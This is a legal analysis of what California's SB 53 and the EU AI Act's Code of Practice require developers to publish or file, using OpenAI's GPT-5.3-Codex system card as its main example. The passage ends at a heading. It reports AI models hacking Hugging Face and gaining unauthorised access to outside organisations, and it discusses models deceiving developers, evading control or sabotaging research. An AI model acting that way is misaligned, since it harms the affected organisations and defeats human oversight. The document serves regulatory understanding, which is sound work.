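# Public system cards and confidential filings under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

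## What must developers disclose under each law, and to whom?

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it put in place. Some companies call it a model card. The cards for leading models cover many topics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, one post in a series, discusses part of the card for a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. It covers sabotage, deception, situational awareness (a model's ability to detect its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested), attacks staged by outside testers, and catastrophic risk.

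Developers wrote model cards and system cards for years before any law required them, and each company decided what to include. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard account of how a machine-learning model performs and what people should use it for. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

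### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature passed it because major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail, according to the findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

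Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. The developer must publish a transparency report each time it deploys such a model. A smaller company's report can contain little more than practical facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, whose revenue together with their affiliates passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Under the deeming clause, a system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report.

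SB 53 also requires two kinds of confidential filings to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large frontier developers must submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents, with the details anonymized and aggregated.

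SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that hurts someone; loss of control of a model that hurts someone; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and deception by a model against its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all four. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

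### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires nearly all providers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the providers.

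Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act are short and general. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers may choose to sign, supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security to Article 55. Providers that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

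At the start of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The Code's filing rules therefore bind most of the leading American laboratories, which chose to sign, but not some developers of widely used models.

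### The documents side by side

The table sets out the main documents in both regimes. Entries marked "Code" apply to signatories. The others come from the statutes.

| Document | Recipient | Timing | Public, confidential or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** transparency report, which may be a system card | Anyone, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Public, with limited redaction |
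| **SB 53:** frontier AI framework (large frontier developers) | Anyone, on the developer's website | Review at least yearly; publication of material changes within 30 days | Public, with limited redaction |
| **SB 53:** summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use (large frontier developers) | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing | Confidential |
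| **SB 53:** critical safety incident report | Cal OES; another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Confidential, though the state may pass it to other government bodies |
| **AI Act:** notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will | Confidential filing; the Act provides for a public list of such models |
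| **AI Act:** summary of training content | Anyone | By the model's release on the EU market | Public |
| **AI Act:** information for companies building on the model | Those companies | From release, with updates | Shared with them; publication optional |
| **Code:** Model Documentation Form | The provider keeps it; the AI Office may ask for items | Complete at release, then kept current | On request only |
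| **Code:** Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the provider's confirming it | Confidential; public summary where necessary |
| **Code:** Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | By release, with a short delay allowed in some cases | Confidential; public summary where necessary |
| **AI Act and Code:** serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | Confidential |

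The California and EU regimes both combine publication with private filing, but they divide the material differently. In California, the main account of a released model's risks is public, and private filings cover internal use and incidents. Under the Code, the main account is the Model Report, a fuller risk analysis that goes to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The two regimes are closer on incident reporting. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, groups SB 53 with the Code because both vary the reporting deadline with the severity of the event, whereas New York's RAISE Act sets 72 hours.

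Providers keep their technical documentation themselves and give it to the AI Office only on request. The Model Documentation Form is a template for facts such as the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use. A signatory fills it in, keeps it current and retains old versions for ten years. The form marks each item with its intended audience: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies building on the model. Those companies receive the items marked for them without a formal procedure. A request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must go through the AI Office.

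A complete form may sit in a company's files for years without any official reading it. An outsider cannot tell from a published system card whether the form exists, let alone whether it is accurate. By contrast, a signatory must send the Model Report even if nobody asks for it.

### Which models count

Both laws set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth of that. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties in Article 53 of the Act begin at around 10^23.

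SB 53's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals also mention the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces, but SB 53 does not. A small model that learned largely from a bigger model's output could therefore have a higher count under the AI Act than under SB 53.

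A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in total is at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. In California, its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, whatever the company's revenue, even if the developer counts as large because of another, bigger model. SB 53 encourages but does not require incident reports about such smaller models.

If the developer offers the same model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55. If it has signed the Code's safety chapter, it must also send a Model Report. It may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this. If it later uses a further 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is also a frontier model in California.

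The example is close to current practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. Whether the figure includes reinforcement learning matters for SB 53. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it does. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic's count and California's cover much the same computation.

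For many of these models, a system card may be voluntary in California while the EU's duties apply in full, provided the model is above 10^25 operations. It is hard to tell which models these are, because Kaplan's statement covers "most" of them without listing any. In the thread that backslashN started, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may exceed it. If that is right, SB 53 did not require the long Opus 4.6 card that Mowshowitz reviewed. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and was revising that estimate sharply downwards. If a close observer can be that far off, a member of the public is unlikely to know whether a missing card breaks the law.

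According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill excluded models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. A National Law Review summary infers that the law's scope will probably change, which may be too confident because the department can only recommend changes and the Legislature would have to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the threshold by delegated act, and it can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk.

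California nonetheless faces pressure for change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies. These proposals have not yet changed the 10^26 threshold.

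### Penalties

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

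The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so they can still be fined at roughly the size where California's penalty no longer applies. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a formal request for documents or gives misleading information in response, which helps enforce the rule that providers must supply the Model Documentation Form on request.

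## Can a published system card satisfy SB 53?

A system card can serve as the transparency report under SB 53 if it contains the required information, but it cannot replace anything else the law calls for. Both rules come from section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, in the version the governor signed in September 2025.

### The contents of a transparency report

Subdivision (c) of that section contains two lists. The first applies to every frontier developer and has seven items:

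- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

The second list applies only to large frontier developers, which must add four summaries. The table matches each summary to material from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which OpenAI published with a coding model on 5 February 2026.

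| Summary that SB 53 requires | Matching material in the GPT-5.3-Codex card |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework | Tests of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking ability and skill at AI research |
| Results of those assessments | "High" capability assumed in biology and hacking, but ruled out in AI research; success in 80% of simulated network attacks, against 53% for the previous Codex model |
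| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Hacking tests by the security company Irregular; sabotage tests by Apollo Research; early access for American and British government institutes |
| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Monitoring of users, attempts by expert testers to defeat the safeguards, and review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

Under the deeming clause, paragraph (3), a developer that publishes the information in either list as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card", is "deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". Compliance depends on the document's contents rather than its title, so a blog post with all eleven items would pass, but a system card that omits the supported languages would not satisfy the first list. The word "applicable" means that each list applies separately, so a card can satisfy one and fail the other.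 The clause mentions no other part of the law.

The Codex card seems to meet the second list comfortably. It is less certain to meet the first, although those items are much easier to supply. The card has a publication date and some discussion of intended use, but it lists no supported languages and gives no way to contact the company. OpenAI may provide both elsewhere on its website. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because the statute calls for a report "containing all" of the items and the deeming clause refers to a single larger document. A cautious company would put a half-page table of basic facts in every card.

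A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but sharing it mainly for development or testing does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it must publish a report. Large developers also have some control over what counts as a substantial modification, since each must explain in its own framework how it decides that a changed model needs new disclosures.

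### How much detail a summary needs

Law firms noticed the deeming clause early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* gives the natural reading, that developers who already disclose the required information in their system cards would comply. However, it describes transparency reports as a duty of all frontier developers and lists risk assessments among their contents, without making clear that smaller developers don't have to include them. It also refers to publishing "assessments", but the statute requires only summaries.

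In *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), ZwillGen agrees that a card can fulfil the duties but warns that companies may need to update existing cards to reach the "level of specificity mandated by SB 53". That is sensible advice for a client, but the statute does not specify how detailed the four summaries must be or define "summary".

Some of the wording favours short summaries. Paragraph (4) encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require it, so the Legislature evidently expected some lawful reports to fall below that standard. Other provisions favour more detail. The second list includes assessments and their results as separate items, so a developer must disclose both. The act also calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes, one of which was to correct inconsistent and insufficient reporting. The ban on misleading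 statements also limits selective reporting, because a summary of only the reassuring tests could mislead even if every sentence were accurate.

A few plain sentences on each assessment and its outcome would probably satisfy SB 53, but a bare assurance that the company had tested the model and found the risk acceptable probably would not. Compliant cards could therefore vary widely in length. Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* puts the Codex card at 33 pages and the Claude Opus 4.6 card, which Anthropic released the same day, at 212, with a sabotage report of about 50 more. The Codex card's shorter length does not by itself violate SB 53.

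SB 53 does not expressly empower any agency to decide whether a developer's summary is adequate. Cal OES may make regulations recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the law's definitions. A dispute over a summary would therefore probably reach court through a suit by the Attorney General. In November 2026, more than a year after the governor signed the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be among the choices facing California. The same uncertainty affects system cards, because they contain summaries of assessments that developers made under those frameworks.

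### What a card cannot replace

A large developer's frontier AI framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the decision to release a model, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. A company could publish its framework and a system card in the same file, but it would still have to follow the framework.

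Companies send their regular summaries of risk from internal use to Cal OES, not to the public. The Codex card includes a section on internal deployment, but that section cannot replace a filing, because the duty to file is in subdivision (d), which the deeming clause does not cover. If OpenAI assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of the model, it must also send Cal OES a summary. The duty applies to "any assessment", so its value depends on how often companies assess this risk. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to assessing risk from internal use, but it sets no minimum number of assessments.

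SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests and requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that permission does not mention the summaries. The yearly report on incidents does not cover them either. The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

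Critical safety incidents require separate reports to Cal OES. The reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. A card published at a model's release cannot cover later incidents, and updating the card would not count as a report to Cal OES.

Publishing a card also creates legal exposure because system cards contain many statements on subjects covered by SB 53's ban on false statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but the deeming clause does not protect false statements in a card.

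### What developers may redact

Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company might remove two paragraphs on how testers defeated a safeguard and add a note saying that the missing text would help attackers.

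SB 53 does not require the company to send those two paragraphs to the state. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, gave officials a right to unredacted safety protocols on request, according to ZwillGen. California's five-year rule at least preserves the full text for an investigator who demands it later.

The redaction rule matters less for system cards, where SB 53 requires only summaries, than for the framework, which a large developer must publish in its own right. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity section of the Codex card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, without details that attackers could use. Because every summary leaves something out, OpenAI probably had no duty to list and justify each omission.

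Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. A developer presumably cannot redact filings that go solely to the government. Martinez sees a danger for companies that hold other firms' secrets under non-disclosure agreements, because an internal risk assessment may contain licensed data or an outside tester's methods, and sending these to Cal OES could breach the agreement. Even in published documents, the trade-secret ground for redaction protects only the developer's own secrets. To remove a partner's secrets, the developer would have to argue that some federal or state law requires it, and might face a penalty if it removed too much.

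Martinez is right about the text, which applies "when a frontier developer publishes documents", but the danger is narrower than this suggests. Cal OES receives a summary of each internal assessment, so the developer can usually leave out a partner's data without redacting anything. The exemption from records requests and the limits on staff access also make a leak less likely. Giving a secret to the state can still breach a contract despite these protections, but non-disclosure agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law compels, as Martinez acknowledges. The main difficulty is with optional disclosures, such as an incident report about a model below SB 53's threshold, which an ordinary exception for compelled disclosure may not cover. Martinez advises writing SB 53 disclosures, including the optional ones, into new agreements, which would resolve most of these problems.

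### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which the company sets risk levels and matching safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating triggered special safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing the model without them. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research.

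OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its defence relies on a note in the system card, where the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote that readers could think High cybersecurity capability always required the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

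Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Mowshowitz also found the passage clear.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy is thin even if it reads the framework correctly. In the card, the company admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It also reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks, and adds that a US government institute saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. These observations cast doubt on a firm conclusion that the model lacked the autonomy to try to escape or sabotage research unaided, which is the scenario OpenAI had in mind, though they do not prove that it could succeed. Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI should have treated autonomy the same way as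 cybersecurity, where it rated the model High because it could not rule that level out. I find no easy answer to this in OpenAI's reply, although whether the framework required equal caution about autonomy is a separate question.

OpenAI could not easily argue that it had the safeguards in place anyway. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The outcome therefore depends mainly on what the framework required.

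The deeming clause does not protect OpenAI from the Midas Project's complaint, which was about the company's conduct, though much of the evidence came from the system card itself. The duty to comply with a framework is in subdivision (a), which the clause does not cover, and the penalty section lists a breach of the framework separately from a failure to publish. The good-faith exception does not help either, because it covers only statements. OpenAI's openness about the ambiguity might defeat a charge that it misled the public, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

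SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if the note in the card materially changed the framework, but OpenAI promised in the card only to make the meaning clearer in "future versions". If the note merely explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had nothing more to publish.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan that it chose and can change, and to be honest about it. Mowshowitz thought this had a perverse effect, because OpenAI was in trouble for making good commitments and being candid about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse of a violation.

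Johnston repeated the argument in July 2026, after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, saying that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the hack is little evidence of what the earlier model could do in February. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), which reported Johnston's remark, describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. OpenAI chose the framework's contents, but SB 53 requires the company to comply with it.

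In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Codex complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta's statement, which concerned developers' responsibility for preventing cyberattacks by their models. As far as is publicly known, Bonta has taken no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

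## Can a published system card satisfy the EU Code of Practice?

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex comes close to meeting California's publication duty, but a card like it would not be enough for the EU's AI Office. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI must give the AI Office a Model Report. Commitment 7 of the Code's safety chapter sets out what the report must contain. A company may publish its Model Report as a system card, but the report must contain much more than developers normally publish, and the company cannot remove parts of it to protect trade secrets. A typical system card can therefore serve only as a public summary of the Model Report.

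### What a Model Report contains

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the contents of the report in five measures, numbered 7.1 to 7.5. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the working groups of independent experts that drafted its safety chapter. In their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, which may explain why the chapter requires so much of each.

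Under Measure 7.1, the company describes in general terms the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, its training method and data, and how these differ from the company's other models. It also describes each version on the market or in use, and how people use the model, including to build or test other models. It specifies how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message).

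Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why it judges the model's risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, if a company argued that a model was safe because it could not finish a simulated cyberattack, the company would have to explain how far short the model fell and whether better tools might let it succeed. The company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

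Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's full abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. For each evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because the test was faulty. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples.

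The same measure requires the company to describe every safety and security protection it has in place. The company must name the kinds of attacker it aims to keep out, explain how its defences do this, and state the limits of its safeguards. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new protections it intends to add.

Measure 7.4 also requires any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. A company must explain its choice of outside evaluator or justify not using one. The company supplies the reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This avoids part of the problem Andrea Martinez saw in California, where a filing might breach a non-disclosure agreement with an outside tester.

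Measure 7.5 concerns changes in the wider risk landscape. Examples include a newly discovered relationship between computing power and ability that suggests new ways to improve models, a much more efficient architecture, and models whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. Some of this information would be among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

The Model Report is still not a complete technical record. Measure 7.1 requires only a high-level description of the architecture. Under Measure 10.1, the company keeps the detailed description on file and gives it to the AI Office only on request, much as it does with the Model Documentation Form. The level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies may write less if they lack the capacity.

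### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which includes the company's reasons for releasing the model, but the test results behind those reasons can wait for the full report. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, so if it used the whole extension, its full report was due three weeks later, on 26 February.

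A system card usually describes a model at its release, but a signatory must keep its Model Report current. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better testing methods. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before putting the new version on the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and then five business days to give the AI Office the approved version.

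For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update, even when they involve a similar model rather than the one in the report. This rule became important in July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to the AFP story *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). The Code does not restrict "similar" models to those of the same company, so a rival with a comparable model might also have had to revise its report.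 The published cards do not show whether any company revised its report.

### Publication without redaction

A Model Report can be public. Measure 7.7 gives "a publicly accessible link" as one example of how a signatory may provide access, alongside a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. Under the text of the Code, a company that published everything required by Measures 7.1 to 7.5 on its website could send the AI Office the link.

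The European Commission's filing instructions are stricter. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page requires providers to submit documents, including Model Reports, through EU SEND, a secure platform. Because signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, a prudent company would use EU SEND even for a report that anyone can read online. The company could presumably upload a copy of its system card, but just posting the card on its website would not be enough.

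The rule on redaction is a much bigger obstacle. A signatory must provide the Model Report without redactions unless national security laws that apply to the signatory require them. For example, a company could remove classified test results about nuclear weapons if American law forbade it to share them. California's redaction rule also lets a company remove trade secrets and passages that would help an attacker from a published document, but the Code does not allow either redaction in the Model Report.

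Measures 7.1 to 7.5 separately require the missing material, so a company could not excuse its absence by saying that the card never contained it and nothing was redacted. A card without random samples fails Measure 7.3 whether the company deleted them or never included them.

A system card could therefore be the whole Model Report only if the company published its security measures, development plans and training advances, which competitors and attackers could then read. The Code permits this, but few companies would want to do it.

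### The public summary

An ordinary system card could more realistically serve as the public summary described in Measure 10.2. Signatories must publish a summarised version of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. The company may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken those safeguards, and the measure does not require it to mark or explain the omissions.

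Most cards for leading models would probably pass this test. The Codex card reports OpenAI's findings on dangerous abilities and describes its safeguards, and the measure sets no minimum length.

The Code is less clear about when a company must publish anything. Measure 10.2 does not define "necessary" or specify who decides, so the company makes the first judgement. A reasonable argument for publication is that outside researchers cannot help assess a model's risks if they know nothing about the company's tests. A company could answer that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risks without the public's help. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" need no published summary. A signatory could therefore release a model in the EU without a system card and still follow the Code, provided it filed the Model Report.

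### Confidentiality under Article 78

Companies can file trade secrets with the AI Office because officials have a legal duty to protect them. Under *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Code applies Article 78 to everything signatories send under the safety chapter.

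Article 78's confidentiality protection has limits. It does not prevent authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings, and it does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct in the public interest.

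Unlike SB 53, Article 78 does not expressly exempt filings from public requests for documents. A journalist could therefore ask the Commission for a Model Report, but the Commission would probably withhold most of it because the EU's rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests.

### GPT-5.3-Codex as a test case

The drafters' statement lists OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model with systemic risk. GPT-5.3-Codex is newer and more capable, so it very probably counts as one too. The table compares the GPT-5.3-Codex system card with the contents of a Model Report.

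| Measure | In the card | Apparent gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **7.1** Description and behaviour | Outline of the model and its intended use for coding; a section on internal deployment | Architecture; system prompt; detailed account of training |
| **7.2** Reasons for proceeding | Risk levels; review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; reasons for not applying the safeguards against misalignment | Safety margins; conditions that would undo the justification |
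| **7.3** Evaluations, safeguards and plans | Results on biology, hacking and AI research; safeguards against misuse | Five random samples per relevant evaluation; full security measures; six-month plans |
| **7.4** External reports | Findings from Irregular and Apollo Research | The evaluators' full reports; reasons for choosing them |
| **7.5** Risk landscape | Comparison with the previous Codex model's hacking ability | Any discussion of new training methods or architectures that change the wider risks |

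The card covers Measure 7.3 least fully, giving mostly scores and descriptions where a Model Report needs raw evidence. The gap under Measure 7.5 may be less significant, because a company with no material changes has little to report there.

These gaps do not show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the company may have given the AI Office all the missing material in a confidential Model Report. It may also have referred to earlier filings or covered several related models in one report, both of which Commitment 7 allows. The Midas Project could base its allegation under California law on documents that OpenAI had published, but outsiders cannot check a confidential Model Report. Even a long and candid system card would not prove that OpenAI had filed one.

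Researchers at Oxford attempted a broader comparison using the Code's third draft, matching passages from AI companies' public documents to the draft's safety measures. They said the matches were not findings of legal compliance. Such a comparison can show which practices companies already describe in public, but not what they will tell a regulator in private.

### What following the Code proves

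Even a complete Model Report does not settle whether a company has complied with the AI Act. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories gain a presumption of conformity, which would mean that regulators treat a company as compliant until someone shows otherwise. But the Code (Samwald et al.) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

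These two descriptions do not strictly conflict, because a presumption that regulators can rebut is not conclusive either. But the Act's wording counts against CSET's reading. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Providers that comply with such a standard get the presumption of conformity, but only for the duties it covers. Article 55(2) has the same rule for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

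A signatory can therefore use its Model Report as evidence that it has met its Article 55 duties, but the Commission can still find the evidence insufficient. Signing still has a considerable practical advantage. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, notes that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A company that follows the Code carefully may therefore seldom notice the difference between this policy and a presumption of conformity, at least until a dispute reaches a court.

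A provider that opts out of a chapter of the Code loses the easier way of showing compliance in that area, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its systemic-risk duties but must find another way to show that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright.

Providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, do not have to send the AI Office a Model Report, because the Code created that document. They have the same Article 55 duties as signatories, but they must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission expects them to submit a report through EU SEND on how they intend to comply, and its full guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with those in the Code. A detailed system card could support such a report, but the company would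 still have to connect its contents to each legal duty and fill the gaps.

### The first information requests

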